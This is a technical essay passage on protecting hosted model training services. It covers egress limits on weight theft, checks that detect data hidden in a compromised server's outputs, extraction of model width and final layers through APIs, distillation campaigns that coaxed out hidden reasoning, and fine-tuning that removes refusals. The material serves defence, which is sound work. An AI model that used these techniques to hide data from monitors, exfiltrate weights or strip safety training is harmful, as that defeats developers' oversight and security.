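The remaining 2.7 TB is text, which compresses well if both sides of the egress limit have the same weaker language model. The model can be public, so it doesn't matter if someone steals it. Both sides use it to predict each next token, and the inner side sends only enough information to identify the actual one. With a method called *arithmetic coding*, the average cost is close to:

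bits for a token = −log₂(the weaker model's probability for it)

If the weaker model gives "blue" a probability of 0.9, the token takes 0.15 bits to encode. At a probability of 0.27 it takes 1.9 bits, still far below the 17.6 bits of the uncompressed token. A compromised machine can ignore the scheme and send weights anyway, but compression still helps because it shrinks legitimate traffic, so the host can set a lower limit on outgoing data.

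Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested this on real chatbot conversations. They used the open model Mistral-7B as the weaker one and trained a LoRA adapter for each of ten topics, such as code and creative writing. Mistral alone compressed the text to 18% of its original size, and the adapter for the right topic compressed it to 9%. When software chose the adapter from the user's prompt alone, the text compressed to 10%. An adapter for the wrong topic still compressed it to 13% on average.

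At 9%, the 4.5 MB of tokens in the example batch shrinks to 0.41 MB, and the year's traffic shrinks to about 240 GB, or half the size of the model. This is still 1.6 bits per token, 16 times Greenblatt's optimistic figure. Text from reinforcement learning may also compress less well than chat, because researchers often sample it with more randomness and training moves the model's outputs away from what the weaker model predicts.

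Both sides must also calculate exactly the same probabilities. The rounding differences that make samplers and trainers produce different probabilities could garble everything after the first mismatch. A host would therefore need carefully matched hardware and software on both sides, or a way to detect failures and resend the text.

Rinberg and colleagues got better compression by letting the text change. When they asked Claude Opus to rewrite its solutions to competition math problems as briefly as possible, the compressed size fell from 7.3% of the original to 3.9%. Choosing the shortest of ten rewrites brought it to 3.4%. Rewritten text might be good enough for a chatbot, but training requires the exact tokens the model produced. A safety researcher looking for signs of malice also needs to read the model's original words.

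The paper's most extreme method sends ten bits. The small model Claude Haiku attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The larger Opus answers them, and Haiku tries again. Only the answers have to cross the data-limited boundary, because a copy of Haiku on the inside can reproduce the questions. A typical uncompressed Opus solution to a competition problem takes about 18,000 bits.

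The headline result is that this recovers 23% to 72% of the gap between the models on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. But Haiku also improved when it answered its own questions, with no help from Opus. These are the shares of problems Haiku solved on its second try, among those it had first got wrong and Opus had got right:

| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers |
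|---|---|---|---|
| School math (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Competition math (AIME) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

The 72% figure comes from only 12 problems. Opus's answers added little or nothing in any of these rows, and most of the improvement seems to come from making Haiku check its work. Rinberg says the method isn't ready for production.

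### Checking the text that leaves

A host can also check whether its servers are sending the text they should. A model samples tokens using random draws determined by a number called the *seed*. A second machine with the same model, prompt and seed should choose almost exactly the same tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to limit how much data a compromised server could hide in its responses.

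In this design, a gateway outside the server logs every prompt, response and seed. A separate, trusted machine replays a random selection. It runs a single forward pass over each finished text, which gives the probabilities at every position without generating the response again. For each token, the machine estimates how likely an honest server would have been to choose it, allowing for rounding differences.

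If the checker would accept only one token at some position, the server can't hide anything there. If it would accept two, the choice between them can carry one bit:

hidden bits at a position = log₂(number of acceptable tokens)

In the experiments, about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token. With two choices at each of these, a server could hide an average of 0.02 bits per token.

Rinberg and colleagues measured the limit on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and responses of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the checker left less than 0.5% of the text's full capacity for hidden data while wrongly flagging 0.01% of honest tokens. An attacker avoiding flags would need more than 200 days for a theft that would otherwise take one day. At 0.5%, the 4.5 MB of tokens in a batch for the example model could hide at most 23 KB, so sending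 as much data as the weights contain would take about 22 million batches.

The host can check a random sample of responses instead of all of them. If 1% of responses carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. This only works if the attacker can't predict which responses the host will check, alter the logs, control the seeds or take over the checker. Checking detects a leak but doesn't stop it, so the host still needs an egress limit to keep the weights from leaving before anyone can respond.

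A false-alarm rate of 0.01% means about 205 false alarms in a batch of 2,048,000 tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses this by combining evidence from many responses. The monitor first measures how often honest responses contain unusual mismatches. It then keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises when such mismatches are more common than expected and falls when they are not. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. This limits the chance of a false alarm to 1% however long the monitor runs, provided the prompts and software stay similar to those used for that measurement.

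They tested it on simulated streams of 250 responses from four models. It caught every case of the simpler of two kinds of leak, typically within 6 to 14 responses, and never raised a false alarm. An alarm triggered by a single suspicious token missed all of those leaks and went off on nearly every stream without a leak. The comparison is slightly unfair to the 2025 paper, which left open how to combine evidence across tokens.

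Some slower leaks, at a few hundredths of a bit per token, went unnoticed on some models. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking 500 GB would take about 130 trillion tokens, more than a century of traffic from the 100 researchers. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens, so secrets this short need other protection.

Training makes this kind of checking harder. To replay a response, the checker needs the adapter that produced it, and in reinforcement learning the adapter changes at every step. Keeping a 5 GB copy for each step of a 100-step run would take 500 GB of storage. With Tinker's in-flight updates, the checker would also need to know which version of the weights produced each part of a response.

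Checking would cut what a token can hide to less than a tenth of a bit, but a logprob could still hide much more. Suppose two honest machines agree on a logprob only to within 0.01. A 32-bit number near −1.3 is precise to about 0.0000001, so the checker can't verify roughly 16 bits of it. The 2025 paper recommends not showing users logprobs at all. A training interface could instead round them coarsely enough that honest machines almost always agree, or keep them on the host.

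### Setting the limit

If the host kept checkpoints on its own servers, computed losses there and compressed text, the 100 researchers would receive about 240 GB a year. Limiting downloads to that amount would keep a complete copy of the model from leaving for about two years. To rule out theft over the network permanently, the host would have to retire the model or stop the service before total downloads reached 500 GB.

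*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) finds that attackers could compress weights further than people had assumed, so the true threshold is lower than 500 GB. If attackers compressed the example model to 250 GB, the researchers' traffic would reach the threshold in about a year.

Greenblatt proposes making partial copies less useful by regularly rearranging the weights in ways that don't affect the model's output. Pieces copied at different times would then no longer fit together easily, so this could help most against slow leaks.

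A limit based on average traffic would block legitimate work at busy times, so the host can allow short bursts while enforcing a daily total. A reader of Rinberg's post objected that someone would notice if every response were nonsense for a day. Rinberg agreed that an attacker probably couldn't use all the traffic, and said that using 10% of it would make the theft take ten times as long. He treats the limit as a backup that gives the host time to respond even if its monitoring fails at first.

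Much stricter limits would leave little room for training. RAND's example limit of 1% of the model's size per year would allow 5 GB, or 50 MB for each of the 100 researchers. At 20.9 MB per step, each could take two reinforcement-learning steps a year. With all the savings above, each could take about 120 steps, enough for a single run. Quotas per user would keep one person from using up the total, but a device outside the compromised machine would have to count the traffic. An attacker who controls the machine could assign traffic to any account.

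At least one laboratory, Anthropic, limits outbound data. It announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The controls let its security systems block unusual outbound traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the model weights before someone noticed. It said the work had also forced it to find out how data was leaving its internal systems.

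The 2025 paper on checking responses, which has a co-author at Anthropic, cites this as an example of using egress limits to get strong guarantees. The announcement itself, however, gives no figure for the limit and describes the strongest protection as a future goal.

Egress limits protect adapters much less, because adapters are small. Rinberg considers a team that uses a public model with a private 100 MB adapter and receives 1 GB of output a day. Under a limit just high enough for this traffic, an attacker could extract the adapter in 2.4 hours. Most of Tinker's customers are in a similar position.

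## What do correct outputs reveal about the weights?

An egress limit covers the worst case, in which an attacker controls the machine that holds the weights. But even when the host is secure and every response is correct, the numbers in the responses depend on the weights, and a client can sometimes use those numbers to infer information about the weights. This is called *model extraction*. Researchers have used it to find the dimensions of several commercial language models and to recover the final layer of two. No one appears to have published a way to recover such a model's deeper layers from its outputs, but nearly all of this work used ordinary text-generation APIs, which return less information than a training interface does.

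### Why a model's width shows in its outputs

The last step of a language model multiplies a matrix, W, by a *hidden vector*, the list of numbers the earlier layers computed from the prompt. The result is one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities. The hidden vector's length is the model's *width*, d. The imaginary trillion-parameter model from the previous section has a width of 10,000 and a vocabulary of 200,000. All 200,000 logits come from the same 10,000 numbers, so they can't vary independently.

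A model with four tokens and a width of two shows the effect:

| Token | Row of W | Logit when the hidden vector is (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| green | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| gray | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| red | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The last column is the sum of the two before it, because (3, 4) = (2, 1) + (1, 3). Any other hidden vector of two numbers is also a linear combination of (2, 1) and (1, 3), so its logits are the same combination of the first two columns of logits. A client who sees only the logits will notice that every column after the first two is a combination of them, and can conclude that the width is 2.

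Most APIs return logprobs, which are the logits minus a constant that changes from prompt to prompt. The constant hardly hides the pattern, because *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that the logprobs of a model with width d span at most d + 1 dimensions. Subtracting one token's logprob from the others removes the constant. In the four-token model, the logprob of "red" minus that of "blue" is always the negative of "green" minus "blue".

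The client can learn W from the same data only up to an unknown d × d mixing of its columns. Doubling every number in W and halving every hidden vector leaves the logits unchanged, and so do many other mixings if the hidden vectors change to compensate. In the imaginary model, W has 200,000 × 10,000 = 2 billion numbers, or 0.2% of the total.

### What two teams recovered in 2024

Two teams used this argument to attack commercial models at about the same time. The models' APIs returned only a few logprobs per position, but they also let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens with a setting called *logit bias*. The researchers used this setting to recover the hidden logits.

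In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) estimated the widths of five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five estimates were exact.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
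| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The team extracted the whole matrix for both ada and babbage, and later deleted what they had extracted. After allowing for the unknown mixing, the extracted matrices matched the real ones to within 0.0007.

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) studied gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. They estimated a width between 4,600 and 4,650 from nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, a power of two, and that corrupted outputs had inflated the estimate. OpenAI had asked Carlini's team not to publish the width, so readers can't check the guess.

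Finlayson and colleagues thought providers might prefer not to fix the leak, because the set of outputs a model can produce works as a signature that customers could use to detect an unannounced change of model. In their tests on small open models, one full set of logits was enough to identify the exact training checkpoint it came from.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang et al., 2026) reports that by 2026 most commercial providers had dropped logit bias and returned a logprob only for the token the model chose. The restriction is not universal. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested the model endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Of the 710 that responded, 164 returned logprobs, with 5, 8 or 20 per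 position.

### What still leaks from restricted APIs

Ellis and colleagues found that a single logprob per generated token is still enough to estimate a model's width. On 32 open models, their estimates were off by 23% on average. Four were exact and 12 were within 10%. They also estimated depth and parameter count by timing responses to long prompts, which take longer in deeper models. For models above 3 billion parameters, these estimates were accurate to within about 53%.

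The method typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, at 12 to 190 times the cost of Carlini's attack. At Tinker's price for reading prompts, that many tokens would cost $78,000 with Qwen3-8B and $2.4 million with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Someone who only wants a rough estimate of a model's size could pay much less by asking it obscure questions.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes that approach, using 1,400 facts that a model must have memorized because it can't work them out. The year an organization was founded, for example, is one of roughly 500 possibilities, so storing it takes about 9 bits. Larger models can store more such facts, so comparing a model's score with those of open models of known size gives an estimate of its parameter count.

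Outputs also reveal small numerical details. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, inferred from one API call that GPT-4 computed its logits in a 32-bit format and GPT-4o in a 16-bit one. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, showed that a host that offers logit bias can leak information about the weights even if it returns no logprobs. They recovered the full output matrix of a very small model (512 tokens by 64 dimensions) from its token choices alone, again up to an unknown mixing. Rounding errors revealed the constant that logprobs normally hide. A host can prevent this leak by subtracting the largest logit before it adds the bias.

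None of these results reveals weights before the final layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to earlier layers, because those are nonlinear. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models published in November, still uses their work as its example of recovering a language model's exact parameters.

### How much does each training call reveal?

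A host with secret weights can't assume these results hold for a training interface, because clients control more of the calculation there. No published study appears to have tested extraction through such an interface, so the table separates what each output could reveal in principle from what researchers have measured.

| What the call returns | What it could reveal | What researchers have measured | A coarser version |
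|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | Approximate size; probabilities, slowly | Size estimates from factual questions | Text alone, with response times blurred |
| One logprob per target token | Width, then the final matrix up to mixing | Width to within 23% on average, when the client couldn't choose the tokens | Rounded logprobs, or one rounded loss per example |
| Many logprobs per position | The same, in fewer calls; the number format | Five exact widths and two final matrices | The top 20, rounded, and the total probability of the rest |
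| Pooled hidden states | Width at once; the final matrix exactly, if logits are available too | A private final layer on top of a public network | Similarities between texts, or only the loss |
| Gradient norm | A combined constraint on weights and activations | Nothing | A warning when the norm is unusually high |
| Expert-routing metrics | The number of experts and how many each token uses | Nothing, though it follows from their definition | Averages over large batches |
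| Trained adapter | Layer sizes; traces of activations and gradients | Nothing for a secret base model | Analyses that the host runs on the adapter |

Sampled text gives the same information about probabilities as logprobs, but it takes far more calls to collect. To measure a probability of 0.27 to within about 0.001, a client would need around 200,000 samples from the same prompt, whereas one logprob gives the probability directly. Researchers need the text, so an interface can coarsen little except the timing. Tinker's clock cycles should already blur the timing of training calls.

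A client can learn more from **target-token logprobs** on a training interface than on a chatbot API. Ellis and colleagues had to keep sampling until each token they needed appeared, which accounts for much of their cost. A Tinker client names the tokens to score. For the imaginary model, the width argument needs slightly more than 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million logprobs, and 49 ordinary batches return that many. A host that offers logprobs should therefore assume that clients can find out the model's width.

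The host could instead return one loss per example, which would still let researchers find the examples the model predicts badly. But a client could give every token except one a weight of zero, and the loss would then reveal that token's logprob. To prevent this, the host would need to round the losses or require a minimum number of tokens with nonzero weight. Rounding also makes ordinary logprobs less precise. It is unclear how much protection rounding gives, because the errors partly average out over millions of values. Carlini's team ran only preliminary tests of adding noise, and warned that it could make a model less useful.

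**Many logprobs per position** reveal the same pattern in fewer calls. Thinking Machines Lab lets clients request logprobs at each position for either the most likely tokens or a list they choose, up to a limit set by the server. With a secret model, the choice of tokens matters more than their number. The 20 most likely tokens differ between prompts, so the results are harder to align across prompts, and these tokens are usually the ones researchers want anyway.

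Full-vocabulary logprobs could eventually reveal more than the final layer's dimensions. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) proves that an algorithm with access to full logits can efficiently learn a model whose logits follow a simple pattern across whole sequences. Real language models approximately follow this pattern. The learned model would have similar outputs to the original, but its weights could be entirely different.

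**Pooled hidden states**, which Fireworks AI returns for custom losses on embedding models, reveal the width immediately because it is the length of the vector. They are more dangerous in combination with logits. In the four-token model, suppose the client knows that the hidden vectors (2, 1) and (1, 3) gave "blue" logits of 2 and 1. If the row for "blue" is (a, b), then:

2a + b = 2

a + 3b = 1

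The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, which gives the true row, unmixed. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 study that recovered a private final layer in much this way, because the layers below it were public. Nobody seems to have measured this for a model that is secret throughout. Returning only the similarities between texts is safer, because they stay the same if all the vectors rotate together and so don't reveal the vectors' orientation. A large enough table of similarities would still reveal the width.

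A **gradient norm** is the overall size of the gradient, which researchers watch to catch unstable runs. In the one-weight model, the norm would reveal the weight, up to its sign. A real adapter's norm combines tens of millions of gradients into one number, so each value reveals very little, but a client can request more norms on examples it chooses. Full gradients are a greater risk. According to Carlini and colleagues, a 2019 study used them to copy a small two-layer network almost exactly. That method doesn't scale to language models, which take tokens as input, use different activation functions and are much larger. Thinking Machines Lab describes the metrics from an optimizer step only as key-value pairs, so it is unclear whether they include the norm.

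Expert-routing metrics are an easily overlooked source of information about a model's architecture. Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.ForwardBackwardOutput* lists several that Tinker returns only for mixture-of-experts models, so their presence shows that the model is one. One metric is the fraction of experts that received at least one token. If a batch contained one token and the model sent it to 8 of 128 experts, the fraction would be 8/128 = 0.0625. Researchers use these metrics to check that training hasn't left most experts idle, and averages over large batches would be enough for that.

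### What can an adapter reveal about its base model?

The gradients that shape an adapter depend on the base model's activations and weights, and the difference between two checkpoints is the optimizer's update. With plain gradient descent, that is just the gradient multiplied by the learning rate. A host that lets clients download an adapter after every step therefore can't count on keeping the gradients secret, even if `forward_backward` never returns them. (Adam hides more, at least at first, because its first step normally keeps little besides the sign of each gradient.)

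No one knows how much of the base model a client could reconstruct this way. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) has the closest measurement, made using several fine-tuned models with their LoRA adapters already merged in. Each merged matrix is the same W plus a different low-rank change, which is enough to work out W approximately. From five merged versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the method recovered a model whose images were almost identical to the original's. It scored 0.009 on a scale where identical images score zero, compared with 0.514 for the fine-tuned versions. A host therefore couldn't make merged exports safe by withholding the separate adapters. But the method needs files that contain W, so it wouldn't work on unmerged adapters, which contain only B and A.

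Other recent work on adapters examines what they reveal about their training data. *W2T* (2026) predicted features of the training data, such as the emotions in a set of texts, from the adapter weights alone. It also predicted how well an adapter would score on a test. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) tried to read an adapter's skill from its weights using the base model's output layer, which outsiders wouldn't have if the model were secret. Neither paper tried to recover the base model's weights.

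An adapter's size limits how much it can reveal about the weights. The adapter in the previous section's example is only 1% of the model's size, and much of what it holds comes from the training data. But a client could train hundreds of adapters, so this limit does little to protect a host that allows unlimited downloads.

Until someone measures the leak, the cautious choice is to keep adapters on the host and run standard analyses there. The host could return, for example, the strength of the change in each layer or the number of intruder dimensions. In the tutoring study, these results would have been enough to show that training had mostly changed the output projection, but they wouldn't have allowed follow-up analyses that the host hadn't anticipated.

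### Copying the behavior instead of the weights

A competitor may not need the weights, because it can train its own model on the original model's answers, which is another form of distillation. The copy has different weights, and usually a different architecture, but it acquires some of the original's abilities. This requires only ordinary access to the model's text, not training calls.

In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared imitating a model from its text with imitating it from its logprobs. They trained a small Qwen model on school math, raising its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%, then tried to pass the skill to a fresh copy of the original model.

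| What the copy learned from | Share of the skill recovered | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The top logprobs on math questions | 12% | 9% |
| Full-vocabulary logprobs on math questions | 56% | 27% |
| The trained model's written solutions | 96% | 43% |

The comparison gives text an advantage because the logprobs covered only the questions, while the text included worked solutions. It still shows that restricting logprobs won't stop imitation as long as the model's reasoning is available.

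Imitation is also the larger practical threat today. A model's final layer is useless on its own, whereas companies have allegedly already built products with distilled data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies and described such campaigns as the core of the companies' development strategy. The same month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that extracted its models' hidden reasoning by manipulating them into reproducing it in their answers, without breaking into anything.

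Both companies responded by making the reasoning harder to obtain. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that its new methods reduced the amount of harvested data by 90% to 99%. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

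That defense conflicts with reinforcement learning on a hosted model, because the client normally receives each full rollout, including the reasoning. The host could instead withhold the reasoning and return only an ID for it along with the final answer. Researchers could still reward correct answers, but they couldn't read the reasoning for signs of deception or grade its individual steps.

Unlike most chatbots, a training interface such as Tinker also gives imitators the model's logprobs for any text they submit, through `compute_logprobs`. A competitor could therefore use the secret model as the teacher for on-policy distillation, provided the two models use the same tokenizer. OpenAI's API once returned logprobs for the user's own text too, but the company removed the option. A host with a secret model could limit the call to text that the model had generated, but this would also rule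 out legitimate distillation research.

Limits on volume would do little to stop an imitator. Each of the 100 researchers in the previous section's example runs 6,000 steps a year with 512 rollouts per step, which produces about 3 million responses. Five of them would generate almost as many responses as the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint. Rollouts on a narrow set of math problems would make poor training data for a general-purpose copy, so the host could identify an imitator better by the range of subjects in a client's prompts than by the number of prompts.

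## What can a user train into a model, and what can the host see?

A client can also misuse a hosted model without copying anything, by training it to do what its developer taught it not to do. The weights stay secret, and the host runs the altered model. Fine-tuning can remove a model's *refusals*, its trained habit of turning down dangerous requests, even when the customer only wanted a more useful assistant.

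### Losing refusals, on purpose or by accident

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured both cases soon after OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They collected 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, the most harmful.

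| Training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly, another ordinary instruction dataset | 4.5% | 23.9% |

The starting rates differ because the system prompts differed. The job with ten examples cost less than $0.20. Training on Alpaca or Dolly weakened models' safety training, even though neither dataset contains anything meant to do so. The rate for the open model Llama-2-7b-Chat rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after training on Alpaca. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Tinker users choose both settings themselves, so they can cause this damage without noticing.

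Ten examples can undo most of a model's safety training, although developers use thousands or even millions of examples for it. Thinking Machines Lab points to later research that found refusals concentrated in the first few tokens of a response. If so, further training has to change only a few predictions to change the whole answer.

Qi and colleagues also tried mixing in examples of refusals. Adding 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples lowered the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Adding 500 to the Alpaca dataset lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did no better. A host that runs the whole job could add such examples to every customer's file. A host that offers training primitives could do something similar by adding the gradients from its own refusal examples before each optimizer step, but this would alter every researcher's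 experiment.

These figures come from models several generations old, and today's models may lose their refusals at different rates. But the weakness remains. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, Thinking Machines Lab asks researchers for safeguards that survive both deliberate attacks and ordinary further training, which suggests the company doesn't have them yet.

### How well do the hosts' checks work?

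Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks. Before training, Microsoft screens the customer's data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and fails the job if any material exceeds a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds, and they don't pay for a job that fails either check.

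OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, including threats, propaganda and instructions for illegal acts. Each category has its own threshold, and OpenAI tells the customer which categories the model failed. Neither company's guide gives the number of harmful models that pass or harmless ones that fail, so outsiders can't judge how well the checks work.

*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that screening training examples one at a time cannot catch every harmful job. Hosts therefore need to test the trained model as well, but a pass or fail result is less reliable than it appears. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained 150 checkpoints from two base models and two datasets, and found that fine-tuning made safety test results worse and inconsistent.

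A host that tests a model on a sample of questions can block or approve it wrongly by chance. If the host wants to block models that answer harmfully more than 5% of the time, it might ask 100 questions and block any model that gives more than five harmful answers. This test would wrongly block a model with a 4% rate of harmful answers about 21% of the time, and wrongly pass one with a 7% rate about 29% of the time. Asking more questions would reduce both errors.

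The host can also change its test. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a dataset that had produced a passing model later produced a failing one, with the same seed and settings. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. This is one customer's account, but a researcher whose experiment depends on a hosted model could lose weeks to such a change.

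*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) replaces the fixed test with an AI agent that investigates each job. The agent can examine the training file and question the model from before and after training, then rates the risk from 0 to 10. Its instructions are to check whether the tuned model refuses harmful requests, whether its harmful answers are specific enough to cause harm, whether it responds harmfully to innocent requests, and whether the problem extends beyond one subject. Comparing the two models helps the agent separate damage from training from flaws that were already there. A fixed test that only counts refusals would rate a model that agrees to everything but writes nonsense no better than one that gives usable instructions.

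### What the host sees in each call

An auditing agent of this kind needs the training data, and how much of it the host has depends on the interface.

| Interface | What the host can inspect | What stays with the client |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded dataset | The whole file before training starts, the settings and the finished model | How the researcher chose the examples |
| Uploaded grader | The prompts, reference answers, grader code, responses and scores | What the researcher plans to do with the model |
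| Primitives with a built-in loss | Tokens, targets, token weights and optimizer settings, one batch at a time | The batches it hasn't sent yet |
| Primitives for reinforcement learning | The same, plus every rollout and its advantages | The reward function and the environment |
| Custom loss run by the client | Tokens and the weights computed from the loss | The loss code and any extra data it uses |
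| Custom loss run by the host | The loss function and all the data sent with it | The purpose of the experiment |

When an interface offers training primitives, the host has to check the loss weights as well as the text. A filter that checked only the text could block a researcher who was using negative weights to train a model away from harmful answers.

A host that offers training primitives also receives the data gradually. Microsoft can finish screening a file before the first optimizer step, but this host sees only the batches sent so far, and the client may choose the next one after looking at the results. The host can examine the batches it has received together, but it can't approve the whole dataset before training starts.

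The host also has to test the trained model at a different point. OpenAI tests a model once, when the job ends, but in reinforcement learning on Tinker, the client samples from a new version of the model at every step. With 100 questions in each of OpenAI's 13 categories, a test would take 1,300 responses, two and a half times the 512 rollouts in the example step considered earlier. It would make more sense for the host to check the rollouts, which it generates anyway, and save the full test for when the client wants to export the adapter or let other people use the model.

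### One batch with two possible purposes

Suppose a client sends Tinker 64 harmful requests, each followed by an answer that complies, gives every answer token a weight of 1, and repeats this for ten optimizer steps. The client may be a researcher studying how quickly a new kind of safety training wears off, or someone who wants a model that will help with a crime. Thinking Machines Lab offers grants of up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research, and its suggested projects include evaluations based on this sort of adversarial fine-tuning.

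In both cases, the host receives the same tokens and weights, computes the same gradients and produces the same adapter. A filter that sees only the batch therefore can't distinguish the two cases, however well it recognizes harmful text.

The client's activity before and after training is more informative. A researcher running a study would probably start from several versions of the model, include a control run on harmless data, save checkpoints at regular intervals and ask each one the same questions. Someone who wanted the model's help would have little use for a control run and would be more likely to train once and then ask a series of follow-up questions about one subject. The host could also ask for a research plan in advance, confirm it with the researcher's institution and compare it with the logs.

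None of this is conclusive, since a patient criminal could imitate a study and an honest researcher might skip the controls. If few clients are criminals, suspicious patterns will mostly come from honest people. Suppose 1,000 clients send batches like this one and ten of them intend harm. If a pattern appears in 80% of the harmful cases and 5% of the studies, the host would flag eight criminals and about 50 researchers. Only about one flag in seven would be correct, so the host should have a person review each flag before suspending anyone.

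### Which remedies survive an export?

A host can test the trained model, vet its users, keep adapters on its own machines and log what customers do. How much these measures help depends on whether the customer can run the trained model elsewhere. An exported adapter for a secret base model is useless without the host, which can refuse to load it. If the base model is public, the customer can run the adapter on any suitable machine.

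| Remedy | Secret base model | Public base model, adapter exported |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the trained model | The host can refuse to serve a model that fails | The host can refuse the export, but can't test what the customer trains afterward |
| Vetting users | The host decides who can train and use the model | The host decides who can train on its service, but the customer can pass the file on |
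| Keeping adapters on the host | The host can withdraw a model at any time | Lost |
| Usage logs | They cover both training and use | They cover only what happened on the host |

Vetting is the safeguard that holds up best when a customer exports a model, because it happens before the customer gets access. Under Thinking Machines Lab's plan for staged releases, vetted people who defend computer systems get fine-tuning access. The company argues that hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than sampling alone but less than a release of the weights, because the host can monitor use, keep its guardrails and revoke access. Once a customer has a working copy elsewhere, the company loses all three controls over that copy.

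A host may also choose not to monitor. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* let the company review customers' use and content, automatically or by hand, but don't require it to. The company can suspend an account immediately if it reasonably decides that the customer's use is a security risk or breaks the rules. OpenAI's *Safety checks* warns that an entire organization can lose access after repeated violations. This gives a company or university a reason to supervise its researchers, but a whole department could lose access because of one person's experiment.

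If the base model is public, a customer the host turns away can train it elsewhere. For a small model, this takes one rented GPU, so refusing the customer achieves little. A large model is harder to train without a host. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, and running it in its standard 16-bit format takes at least 2 terabytes of GPU memory, which 16 H200 GPUs can provide. A service like Tinker removes that obstacle for its customers, including dishonest ones, so its checks still have some value for the largest public models.

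For public models, the more important check comes before the weights are released. Thinking Machines Lab trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and tested them on tasks involving weapons and hacking. These versions gave no more help than existing open models, and the company concluded that the release would add no material risk. This is better evidence of safety than Inkling's score of 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a test of refusals listed in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. But the test compares each model with existing open models, so each release may raise the amount of help the next one can give and still pass. A series of releases could all pass while the total risk grew. The company says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

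### What the customer has to reveal

The same calls expose the customer's data to the host. In its terms of January 10, 2026, Thinking Machines Lab promises not to claim ownership of customers' content or train on it, and this content includes what their models generate. The company also promises not to share the content with other companies to improve their technology. It may use the content only to provide the service and comply with the law. The company owns technical data about how customers use Tinker, but that data doesn't include their content.

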